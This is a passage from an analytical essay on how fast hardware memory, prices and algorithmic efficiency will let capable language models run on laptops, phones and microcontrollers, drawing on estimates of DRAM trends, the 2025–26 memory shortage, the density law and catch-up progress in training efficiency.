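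The faster recent figure is largely due to one generation of products, Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then rose sharply as buyers moved to them, so about 1.3 times a year is a safer rate to extrapolate. The estimates for AI chips are also based on data-center hardware, which can cost tens of thousands of dollars per chip, and on peak speeds from specification sheets.

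Computation per dollar matters little for running a language model locally, because memory capacity limits the model's size and memory bandwidth limits how fast it generates text. Memory capacity is the most important trend to track, because a patient user can tolerate slow output.

Computation does matter for some tasks. Ma and Patterson (2026) point out in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that arithmetic speed often limits how fast a model reads a prompt, so a faster processor shortens the wait after a user pastes in a long document. Diffusion models, which include many image generators and refine a whole output over several passes, also depend mainly on computation. Computation per dollar is therefore the better guide to device improvement for the fake-image campaigns in Puri's simulation.

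Memory has improved more slowly than computation. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, the memory capacity and bandwidth of AI chips each grow 19% a year, doubling about every four years. Ma and Patterson report that from 2012 to 2022, one measure of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's processors rose 80-fold while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

The price of a gigabyte of DRAM has the longest record. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte*, it fell about 36% a year from 1957 to 2018, after adjusting for inflation. From 2010 onward it fell only 15% a year in that dataset and 12% in a second one. AI Impacts could not establish where the second dataset came from, and the two may share sources, so the second may not independently confirm the first. The datasets also may not reflect what phone makers pay. Stanford's *Memory Prices*, which continues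 the first series, records the lowest retail prices found.

Extrapolating the long-run trend from 2010 gives a price for 2018 that is about ten times too low. Part of the slowdown is physical. Chips holding 8 gigabits first appeared in 2014, and Ma and Patterson expect quadrupling that capacity to take more than ten years, whereas earlier fourfold increases took three to six. Slower growth in production could explain some of the rest. With b still at 0.68, Wright's law predicts a price fall of 12% to 15% a year if cumulative production grows 21% to 27% a year instead of nearly doubling. The price record alone isn't enough to separate these explanations.

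Memory prices were falling slightly faster just before the recent shortage. Ma and Patterson find that the cost of a gigabyte of DDR4, a common type of computer memory, fell to 54% of its 2022 level by 2025, or about 19% a year.

### What reaches the buyer

Cheaper memory helps a local model only when a manufacturer puts more of it in the device. The table compares flagship products of the same kind released a few years apart. Apple does not publish how much memory an iPhone has, so those figures come from teardowns and benchmark reports. The bandwidths for the iPhone and the Raspberry Pi follow from the type of memory each uses.

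| Device | Period | Memory | Growth per year | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top gaming card: RTX 3090 to RTX 5090 | 2020–2025 | 24 to 32 GB | 7% | 936 to 1,800 | 16% |
| Top MacBook Pro: M3 Max to M5 Max | 2023–2026 | 128 to 128 GB | 0% | 400 to 614 | 20% |
| Top iPhone: X to 17 Pro | 2017–2025 | 3 to 12 GB | 19% | 34 to 77 | 11% |
| Top Raspberry Pi: 4 to 5 | 2020–2025 | 8 to 16 GB | 16% | 13 to 17 | 6% |

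The MacBook Pro is the clearest case of a stall in memory capacity. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* follows the most expensive version through the M3 Max of November 2023, the M4 Max of October 2024 and the M5 Max of March 2026. Maximum memory did not change, so the largest dense model that fits is the same on all three. Memory bandwidth rose by about half, which would raise that model's speed from about 4 tokens per second on the first machine to 6 on the last.

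Apple could have offered more memory in its laptops, since in 2025 it sold a desktop computer with 512 GB of the same kind of shared memory. Laptop memory depends on product and pricing decisions as well as technology, and Apple offers 128 GB only with the higher of the two M5 Max versions. Tsai quotes a report that the cheapest MacBook Pro, with 16 GB and the new M6 chip, has the same memory bandwidth as its M5 predecessor, and that only the 24 and 32 GB versions get the increase, to 170 GB per second.

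Gaming cards have improved less when price is taken into account. The RTX 3090 launched at $1,499 with 24 GB of memory, and the RTX 5090 launched more than four years later at $1,999 with 32 GB. Both provide about 16 GB per $1,000 at launch prices, so memory per dollar did not improve, before adjusting for inflation. In September 2026, the cheapest RTX 5090 cost $4,999, or 6.4 GB per $1,000.

In phones, rated processor speed has grown much faster than memory capacity. Apple rated the neural accelerator in its 2017 phone chip at 0.6 trillion operations per second and the one in its 2023 chip at 35 trillion, though part of that increase probably comes from counting operations at lower numerical precision. Over the same six years, the memory in its best phone grew from 3 GB to 8 GB. The base model of Samsung's largest flagship phone had 12 GB in both 2020 and 2025.

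From these numbers, the memory in a given class of device appears to grow by 0 to 20% a year, in steps. A line of phones can stay at 8 GB for two years and then jump to 12 GB. A model that needs 9 GB would first fit on those phones at the jump, and a smooth curve through the averages can easily miss that date by a year or two.

Ma and Patterson describe a new kind of memory, High Bandwidth Flash, that could break the pattern. It stacks the chips used in solid-state drives so that a processor can read them much faster. One stack would hold 512 GB and deliver about 1,600 GB per second. Flash wears out when a device rewrites it too often, but that hardly matters for storing a finished model, whose weights never change. However, the proposal is for data centers, and a stack could draw up to 80 watts, more than many laptops use in total. Ma and Patterson leave open how a mobile version would work.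 A sudden jump in laptop memory around 2030 therefore deserves some probability but should not be part of the central forecast.

### The price rise of 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024, the market researcher TrendForce forecast that memory prices, excluding the specialized memory in AI chips, would fall 8–13% in the first quarter of 2025 (Asia Business Daily, *Even Including HBM... Overall DRAM Prices May Drop Up to 5%*). By October 2025, it expected prices to rise. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised the forecast increase for the fourth quarter from 8–13% to 18–23%, because cloud companies were ordering more memory for their data centers. DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's price-tracking service, expected contract prices that quarter to be more than 75% higher than a year before.

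Contract prices, which large manufacturers negotiate, understate the increase for other buyers. PC Gamer's *RAM spot prices are down by 5%* reports that the price of a 16-gigabit DDR4 chip on the spot market, where buyers pay the going rate, rose from about $3.20 in March 2025 to about $74.10 in spring 2026, even after a 5% dip. That 23-fold rise is an extreme case, because DDR4 is an older type that manufacturers were already phasing out. *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026) puts the US retail price of a 32 GB kit of the newer DDR5 at about $675 in late November 2026, and still rising. A similar kit cost roughly $100 in the summer of 2025.

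Memory prices are rising because makers of phones and laptops have to compete with data centers for supply from the same few companies. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) projects that the big cloud companies' capital spending will grow 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, with memory and flash storage taking 47% of that spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

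Rising memory prices affect cheap devices first. DRAMeXchange says memory usually makes up 10% to 15% of the cost of a phone's parts, so a 75% rise in memory prices adds as much as 11% to that cost, and makers of budget phones have little margin to absorb it. TrendForce cut its 2026 forecast for smartphone production from slight growth to a 2% fall, and for notebooks from 1.7% growth to a 2.4% fall. The price of the 16 GB Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer, rose from $120 at its launch in January 2025 to $205 in February 2026.

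A manufacturer in this position can raise the price or keep the amount of memory the same, and either choice delays the date when a device at a given price can hold a given model. The shortage doesn't reduce what people can run on hardware they already own. A 128 GB laptop from 2023 can still run every model it could before, as well as any better models of the same size that come out. The rise in prices therefore matters more for forecasts of how many people could run a hazardous model than for forecasts of whether anyone could.

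Analysts expect price increases to slow before prices fall. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) gives TrendForce's estimate that contract prices will rise 10% to 15% in the last quarter of 2026. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives its forecasts for 2027, which are increases of 5% to 10% in the first quarter, 3% to 8% in the second and no more than 5% in each of the last two. Compounded, these increases would make memory 8% to 31% more expensive at the end of 2027 than a year earlier. The same article reports that the research firm Counterpoint expects smaller rises and a stable market by about the middle of 2027. GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026) reports that TrendForce's central scenario has the first broad price decline in the first quarter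 of 2028.

Supply may be tighter than these figures imply. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that industry sources expect the leading manufacturers' shipments to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. TrendForce's forecasts are also uncertain, since in October 2025 it roughly doubled its forecast for a quarter that had already begun. Its date for the turn in 2028 depends on a guess about how much AI companies will spend, and could be off by a year or more either way.

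A forecast to 2030 or beyond depends more on whether prices will return to their old trend line or start falling again from the new level. Nagy and colleagues, who tested the cost laws, forecast from the trend line, so a temporary spike has little effect. Lafond and colleagues, who also tested them, start from the latest price, so a spike raises every later price in the forecast. If prices fall 15% a year, the first method puts the 32 GB kit at about $40 at the end of 2030, and the second at about $350.

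Solar power offers a precedent for prices resuming their decline after a rise. When Nagy and colleagues wrote, its cost had risen for several years because materials were expensive. Experts called the rise a short-lived aberration, and solar panels did soon become far cheaper than before. Ma and Patterson likewise believe that the price of ordinary DRAM will resume its long-term decline. However, TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* notes that large buyers are signing long-term supply agreements, and that the industry increasingly expects profit margins to settle above those of past cycles. The three big manufacturers could earn about $1.7 trillion in operating income from DRAM between 2026 and 2028.

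Profits on that scale show that much of the price rise is margin, since the chips have not become several times harder to make, and high margins usually attract new factories. Under Wright's law, memory should also cost less to make later if the boom leads the industry to produce more of it than it otherwise would have. That effect depends on the number of chips made, so spending that only bids up the price of the existing supply doesn't help. A partial return seems most likely, with little growth in device memory until about 2028 and perhaps 10% to 20% a year after that.

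### Microcontrollers

Microcontrollers follow a separate trend. Most of their working memory is static RAM (SRAM), which sits on the same piece of silicon as the processor. SRAM takes six transistors to store a bit, while DRAM takes one transistor and a capacitor, so SRAM needs far more area per bit. Even in data centers, SRAM capacity has been too small. Ma and Patterson describe how Cerebras and Groq filled very large chips with SRAM to avoid using other memory, but later had to add DRAM because language models no longer fit.

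Manufacturers also make microcontrollers on old processes. The ESP32-S3 in the earlier device table uses a 40-nanometer process, a generation that dates from around 2008. Old processes persist because their factories have already paid for themselves, a design for a modern process can cost tens of millions of dollars, and the flash memory that stores a microcontroller's program is hard to build on the same chip below about 28 nanometers. At 40 nanometers, a megabyte of SRAM takes up about 2 square millimeters before any wiring, on a chip that may measure only a few square millimeters. Moving to a newer process would shrink the SRAM a lot at first, but SRAM has nearly stopped shrinking in the most advanced processes.

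Growth in on-chip memory varies by manufacturer. Espressif's original ESP32 had 520 KB in 2016, and the ESP32-S3, announced in 2020, has 512 KB. Raspberry Pi's RP2040 offered 264 KB for about $1 in 2021, and its successor offered 520 KB for about $1.10 in 2024, so memory per dollar grew roughly 18% a year. STMicroelectronics' high-end chips went from 192 KB in 2011 to 4.2 MB in 2024, or 27% a year, though that comparison ignores price. At 18% a year, memory would take about 45 years to grow from the 8 MB in the device table, most of which is on a separate chip, to the 15 GB that Qwen3.6 27B needs.

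Microcontroller buyers have little reason to push for more memory. A company that orders a million chips for thermostats saves $100,000 for every ten cents off the price, and the thermostats have no use for spare memory. Progress therefore tends to make chips cheaper, and some with 2 KB of memory now cost about ten cents. Under Wright's law, further cuts come slowly because the world already makes microcontrollers by the billion, so cumulative production takes many years to double. With production growing 10% a year and the earlier b of 0.32, cost falls 3% a year.

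Power is a separate limit that cheaper memory does not ease. Many microcontrollers run for months on a battery and are limited to a few milliwatts. In Ma and Patterson's comparison, the low-power DRAM used in phones delivers about 17 GB per second for each watt. A sensor that used 10 milliwatts for this memory could read at most 0.17 GB per second, and a coin-sized battery would last less than three days.

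Some newer microcontrollers have a neural accelerator, which is circuitry for neural network arithmetic. The one in the 4.2 MB STMicroelectronics chip performs 600 billion operations per second. Accelerators work well for recognizing images or spoken commands, because those networks reuse each weight many times on a single input. They help much less when a language model generates text, because memory speed then limits how fast the model runs.

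External memory adds capacity. The ESP32-S3 gets its 8 MB this way, and a newer Espressif chip supports 32 MB. Designers can also leave the weights in flash storage, which is cheap and can hold gigabytes, but small chips read it slowly. At 40 MB per second, a one-gigabyte model would take 25 seconds to generate each token.

A device that needs both memory capacity and speed must have a large DRAM chip and a processor with a wide enough connection to use it. Raspberry Pi's AI HAT+ 2, a $130 add-on board released in January 2026, pairs an accelerator with 8 GB of its own memory, which is enough for a small language model. But a device built this way costs about as much as a single-board computer and uses about as much power, so a forecast should count it as one.

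## How fast the same ability needs a smaller model

In September 2024 Alibaba released Qwen2.5 72B, then one of the most capable open-weight models for the computation used to train it. About seven and a half months later the company released Qwen3 30B A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that outscored it. Aaron Scher compares the two in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The newer model took about a tenth as much computation to train, but its memory requirement was lower by only a factor of 2.4, because it has 30 billion parameters instead of 72 billion. Running it on a set of tests cost more than running the older model, because it reasons at length before answering and the price per token was about the same.

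Researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean a fall in the training computation, running cost or model size needed for a fixed ability. Of these, only model size determines whether a model fits in a device's memory. Few people have directly measured how fast the required size falls, so forecasters often have to infer it from data on training or prices.

### Capability density

Xiao Chaojun and colleagues published the most direct measurement in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, and Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* describes it. They base a model's capability density on how large a standard model would have to be to do equally well.

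The calculation starts with a family of reference models, which the team trains in different sizes with one recipe. For each, the team records the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls smoothly as models get larger and train on more text:

> loss = a × N^(−α) + b × D^(−β)

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the team fits the other four numbers to the data.

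A second curve converts loss into test scores. Models with high loss do no better than guessing. As loss falls, scores rise steeply and then level off near the maximum, so the curve is S-shaped. Together, the two curves predict the score of a reference model of any size trained on a fixed amount of text.

To rate some other model, the team works backwards. It takes the model's test score, finds the loss that goes with it, and solves for the N that would give a reference model that loss. This N is the model's effective size, and

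> capability density = effective size ÷ actual size

A 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. The team found roughly that density for MiniCPM-3-4B, one of its own models, released in 2024. Llama 1, which Meta released in February 2023, had a density below 0.1, so a reference model less than a tenth of its size would have scored as well.

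The trend follows the highest density that any open-weight model had reached by each date. In the first version of the work, this maximum doubled about every 95 days, or 3.1 months. The published version covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, so density grows 2^(12/3.5) ≈ 10.8-fold a year. A 10.8-fold rise in density means that the smallest model with a given ability has 10.8 times fewer parameters. This yearly reduction is close to the tenfold fall Puri found in leaderboard data.

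### What the density figure depends on

If the reference models needed half as many parameters to reach any given score, every density would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. But the estimated trend does depend on how quickly the reference models improve with size. Leaving aside the term for training text, effective size is proportional to loss^(−1/α), where a higher α means faster improvement. If α were 20% higher, the same scores would imply growth of 10.8^(1/1.2), or about 7.3 times a year.

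The reference models all train on the same amount of text, so the training-text term, b × D^(−β), sets a floor under their loss. A model trained on far more text can have a loss near or below that floor. A small gain in score near the floor greatly increases effective size, and no reference model of any size could match a model below it. Large effective sizes also depend on extending the curve beyond the largest reference model the team trained.

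The estimated rate also depends on the tests used. Xiao and colleagues used well-known benchmarks and acknowledged that some models had probably trained on similar questions, which raises their apparent density. They also rated only base models, before the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason at length. In the first version of their paper, they found that density on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, had doubled about every 4.7 months before the release of ChatGPT and every 3.1 months afterwards, which is growth of roughly 6 times a year before and 14 times a year after.

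Much of the rise in density came from training small models on more text. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 on 1 trillion tokens, and 14 months later trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion, which took about 17 times as much computation. People who run the model on a laptop don't pay for that training, but it matters for extrapolating the trend, because each further gain of this kind needs several times more text and computation than the last.

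Compressing a model does not reliably raise its density. Xiao and colleagues examined several models made by removing parts of a larger model or by training a small model to imitate it. They found that only Gemma 2 9B was denser than its original, and suspected that developers had not trained the others long enough after compression.

The model size needed for a fixed ability can't keep shrinking by a factor of near 10.8 a year for long. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. Six years of shrinking at that rate would put the same ability in fewer than 1,000 parameters, but GPT-2's vocabulary alone has about 50,000 entries. The law describes the best models of a two-year period when developers had only just begun to train small models seriously, so it is weak evidence about how fast the required size shrinks in the fourth or fifth year after an ability first appears.

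### The cost of running a model

By some measures, the price of a given ability has fallen even faster than the model size it requires. According to Tsinghua's account of the density law, the price of a million tokens from a model at least as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 at the end of 2022 to about 7.5 cents by August 2024, a drop by a factor of nearly 30 per year.

Better models explain only part of that fall. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate the causes. They multiplied token prices from April 2024 onwards by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark to get the cost of completing it. This corrects for reasoning models, which can be cheap per token but still expensive to use. They then kept only the models that no earlier one had beaten on both price and score, and estimated how fast the cost of a given score fell.

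The price of the same performance on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The fall was almost half as fast when the analysis included every model instead of only the best-value ones. The estimate of technical progress uses open-weight models, because any company can host them and competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. It also divides out the falling price of hardware, which leaves a factor of about 3 a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the adjusted factor as 3.22, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

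The cost of running a model is an imperfect guide to its size. A company hosting a mixture-of-experts model shares the memory for its weights among many users, so it saves money when fewer parameters are active, even if the total stays the same, but a laptop has to hold all of them. Faster software and better use of each chip also lower prices without shrinking the model. Conversely, a smaller model may fit on a phone but be no cheaper to run if it generates ten times as many reasoning tokens.

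The most useful result for forecasting is that the rate varied widely with ability. On the science questions, the cost of reaching the highest band of scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest band fell by a factor of only 1.7. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of the more capable models made greater use of distillation, in which a small model is trained on a larger one's output, and of mixture-of-experts designs. Another likely reason is that the first model to reach a new level is usually inefficient. Developers quickly remove the obvious waste from its successors, and later savings are harder to find.

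If size follows the same pattern, the model needed for a newly reached hazardous ability would shrink quickly from one that needs a server to one that runs on a good laptop, then more slowly towards one that runs on a phone. Applying the first year's shrink rate for five years would give a date that is much too early. The bottom band may exaggerate the slowdown, though, because the price of a very cheap model depends more on overheads than on its size.

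### Less training for the same ability

The longest record of this progress is for training computation. Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI reported in 2020 that training a model to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012, which means the requirement halved about every 16 months. A later study of image classification found a halving every 9 months, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) rounds the rate to a threefold reduction per year.

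The standard estimate for language models comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied 231 models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that the computation needed to pretrain a model to a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The 95% interval for the halving time was 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds roughly to the two- to sixfold yearly fall that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still cites. More recently, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale of capability. Epoch AI uses this scale to estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of about six a year.

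Both try to estimate how much more each unit of computation achieves because of better methods, which is useful for predicting next year's best models. Forecasting what will run on a device requires estimating catch-up progress instead, the yearly fall in the training computation needed to match an ability that some model already has. Catch-up progress can be faster because, once one model has an ability, developers know it is possible, can often learn how it was done, and can use the model's output to train a smaller one.

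Scher measured catch-up from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Scher listed the models that reached the score with less training computation than any before them and fitted a line through them. On the median line, the computation needed fell by a factor of 16 a year. An average that gave more weight to the scores Scher trusted most put the yearly fall at a factor of nearly 60.

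The lines range from a fall of about 2 times a year for one level to about 30,000 times for another, and some rest on only two or three models. A commenter on the post argued that the high averages came from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, both widely seen as using computation wastefully. Scher reran the analysis without them and got 16 and 44. The commenter conceded the point but still thought that a method that could produce a figure of 30,000 could not be reliable.

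The two made fairly close numerical predictions. Scher predicted that the computation needed for one score on the Artificial Analysis index would fall 20-fold in the following year, and the commenter predicted 13-fold. Those predictions are hard to check because Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests in the index. The commenter also expected the true rate of catch-up to be lower than 13-fold a year, because later models are more likely to have been trained for the tests. Scher's overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

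Selecting the most efficient model at each date creates a further bias. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analyzed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Even among models from the same company, after adjusting for release date, the model at the 90th percentile used its training computation 41 times as efficiently as the model at the 10th. Some of that spread is real, and some comes from errors in the data or narrow tuning. A trend line through the most efficient models follows those with the largest errors in their favor, and these errors become more extreme as developers release more models.

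The study by Mertens and colleagues also shows that the rate depends heavily on what one counts. Methods that spread through the whole industry cut the computation needed for a given score 7.5-fold over the period, or a little over 3-fold a year. The least computation any major developer needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell 50-fold, or about 6-fold a year if that took the full 26 months from January 2023. Including small developers raises the fall to about 8,000-fold, or more than 60-fold a year on the same assumption. The MMLU-Pro threshold was only 15% after allowing for guessing, so a tiny model tuned to multiple-choice exams could reach it without being useful for much else.

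For the best models, by contrast, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance to the amount of training computation. So the same data support both the view that the best models improved mainly by getting bigger and the view that the computation needed to match older models fell quickly.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 models to fit a curve showing the score that strong models reach at each level of pretraining computation. On four of six tests, a curve fitted to earlier models still described later ones well. Only mathematics kept advancing steadily. This is hard to reconcile with a tenfold yearly gain in every ability. It suggests that small models may catch up quickly on abilities that developers deliberately train and slowly on others. Few developers set out to make a small model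 good at virology, while programming, which is useful for cyberattacks, gets far more attention.

### Ho's review

Anson Ho, who worked on several of these estimates, reviewed them in 2026 for Epoch AI's newsletter. Including error bars, published estimates range from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300 per year. Ho blames this wide range first on a shortage of data. Many developers do not disclose how much computation they used for training, and tests become too easy before anyone can use them to track a long-term trend.

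The statistical analysis also adds uncertainty. One of Ho's papers relies on the false assumption that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill, a critic, says that correcting this could cut the estimated rate to as little as one-ninth of its current value. Almost none of the estimates fully account for post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions, use tools and reason through hard problems.

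Ho still thinks training efficiency grows severalfold each year, because different methods agree on this and individual comparisons support it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU than GPT-3 did five years earlier, with about the same training computation, which implies that efficiency grew by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. Ho's best guess, counting post-training, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

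That interval is the best single summary, though Ho says the number might change from day to day. It is lower than Scher's and covers most of the results above without taking any of the extreme lines at face value. *The Closing Window* (2026) puts published estimates at 3 to 60 times a year and argues that if training a dangerous model keeps taking less computation, a legal threshold on training computation has to keep falling too.

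### Where the gains come from

A tenfold gain every year since GPT-2 would compound to a millionfold gain by the release of DeepSeek-V3, almost six years later. Ho points out that the two models' designs do not look different enough to explain this. Either the tenfold rate is too high or most of the gain came from something other than design.

Better training text is part of the reason the same ability needs a smaller model over time. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published training recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. The newer text reduced the computation needed 12-fold, and the newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The two improvements were mostly independent, so together they reduced it about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

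This is the cleanest experiment of the group because it varied the training text and the training recipe separately instead of comparing finished products. It is also the most limited. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, enough to train a model of roughly 300 million parameters, and the tests were easy. Patel and Han did not examine post-training or synthetic text (text written by other models). They did study small models, the size relevant to phones and cheaper devices. They think careful selection of text helps small models most, since a small model has little room for useless material.

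Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, also reduces the parameters and training computation needed. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of a language model called BERT with 40% fewer parameters and only 3% of the training computation. The 3% excludes the computation used to train BERT itself. That exclusion is reasonable when estimating catch-up, since larger models already exist and developers do use them. But distillation makes the arrival of a small model depend on developers having access to a larger model's output, so a company can slow the process by restricting access to its best model.

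Some improvements work only at a large scale. In an experiment Ho describes, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the curves to 10²³ operations gives a factor of more than 20,000, but the exact figure deserves little weight because the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale, so a developer who only scales up will appear to make rapid algorithmic progress while using the same few ideas.

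*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes from this work that past progress favored large training runs. If so, applying a rate measured on large models to small models overstates how much the small ones gained. The paper also suggests that developers limited to a fixed amount of computation might find better methods for small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

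Writers still disagree about how few ideas were involved. An online essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, attributes most of the gain from design changes to the Transformer and a 2022 correction in how developers balanced model size against training text. A reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, compares families of models trained at several sizes and finds a gain of more than tenfold on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, without distillation or synthetic text. Patel and Han's results make it plausible that better text explains some of that gain.

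### New figures from Anthropic and OpenAI

Late in 2026, two leading developers published how the pretraining loss of their models had fallen over the years. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes this loss as a measure of how well a raw model compresses text. He notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes.

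Reinforcement learning accounts for large gains. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. Scores also rose from 130 to 140 across Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, with hardly any change in loss. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of these models but scored only 137.

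If post-training raises what a model can do without adding parameters, a smaller model can reach the old level, and an estimate based only on pretraining understates how fast the required model size shrinks. However, part of the gain comes from longer reasoning, so users of a slow device would wait longer for answers. Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining loss alone would push developers towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning. Such models would be easier to run on a device if their weights became available.

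Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress. His explanation seems to conflict with Mertens and colleagues' finding that the best models improved mainly through more computation, but their data stop in March 2025 and rely on outside estimates of computation for many closed models. According to Faisal, Kaplan's post shows that outsiders have long overestimated these figures.

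Such errors can make some estimates of progress too low and others too high. If recent leading models used less computation than outsiders thought, progress at the frontier has been faster than the published figures. Estimates of catch-up compare the first model to reach a level of ability, which is often closed, with later models, which are usually open. Anyone can work out an open model's computation from its size and amount of training text. If the first model's computation is overestimated, the computation needed to reach that level will seem to have fallen faster than it did.

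OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) for the evaluation group METR. OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own code. Radar Digital adds that measures of the models' capabilities did not speed up as much. The lower loss could also come from larger models, which would not help on devices, so the faster fall is a reason to widen the upper end of a forecast a little but not to raise its center by much.

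### From training computation to size

Most of this evidence concerns training computation, which the earlier rule of six operations per parameter per token helps convert into size:

> C = 6 × N × D

where C is the training computation. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found, in the work on a model called Chinchilla, that the best result for a given C comes from using about 20 training tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N gives

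> C = 120 × N², so N = √(C ÷ 120)

Model size therefore scales with the square root of training computation, a relation Gundlach and colleagues also use. By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations has 91 billion parameters. If better methods reach the same ability with 10²³ operations, the model has 29 billion. A tenfold cut in training computation reduces the parameter count by a factor of about 3.2, because the rest of the saving comes from training on less text.

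At a constant number of tokens per parameter, training computation grows with the square of model size. Ho's best guess of a 10-fold yearly fall in training computation therefore implies a 3.2-fold yearly fall in size, and the interval from 2 to 50 becomes 1.4 to 7.1. Scher's 16 to 60 becomes 4 to 7.7. Much of the apparent conflict with the density law comes from comparing falls in training computation with falls in model size. A 10-fold yearly fall in size would correspond to a 100-fold fall in training computation.

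The number of training tokens per parameter, r, has not been constant. Since N = √(C ÷ 6r), size also falls when r rises. Between the small Llama 1 and the small Llama 3, r rose from about 140 to nearly 1,900, or about ninefold a year. If training computation also falls tenfold a year, the shrink rate is √(10 × 9) ≈ 9.5, close to the density law's 10.8. The density law and Ho's estimate may both be about right for 2023 and 2024, when developers were rapidly lengthening the training of small models.

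They have since slowed. Alibaba trained its 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, released a year after Llama 3, on about 36 trillion tokens. That raised r by a factor of 2.4, and √(10 × 2.4) is about 4.9. Another ninefold rise would take more than 300 trillion tokens. Patel and Han report that leading models already reach up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio.

The returns from longer training also run out. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted the loss formula to the Chinchilla data, and their constants can be used to calculate how much more computation it takes to train a smaller model to the same loss. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, halving the size takes about 30% more training computation, and cutting it to a quarter takes about five times the original amount. Below roughly 11 billion parameters, no amount of training text would achieve the same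 loss. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a more generous estimate, which includes distillation, that every 10 to 100 times more computation spent on training cuts the computation needed to run a model by a factor of ten. Better text and methods can shift these limits, but a forecast shouldn't count on longer training alone for more than one further large reduction in size.

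The square-root rule can also predict too much shrinkage. Training a small model to copy the output of a larger "teacher" model reduces training computation but doesn't save much memory. DistilBERT, which was trained this way, needed about 33 times less computation than its teacher. The rule predicts nearly six times fewer parameters, but DistilBERT had only 1.7 times fewer.

The rule doesn't hold for mixture-of-experts models, because their training computation depends on active parameters and their memory use on total parameters. Between the two Qwen models at the start of this section, training computation fell tenfold in seven and a half months, while active parameters fell 24-fold and total parameters 2.4-fold. That drop in total parameters is equivalent to about fourfold a year. Kaplan's ceiling of 10²⁶ operations corresponds to about 900 billion parameters for a dense model trained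 on 20 tokens per parameter, but a mixture-of-experts model with far fewer active parameters could have a larger total under the same ceiling.

### A defensible range

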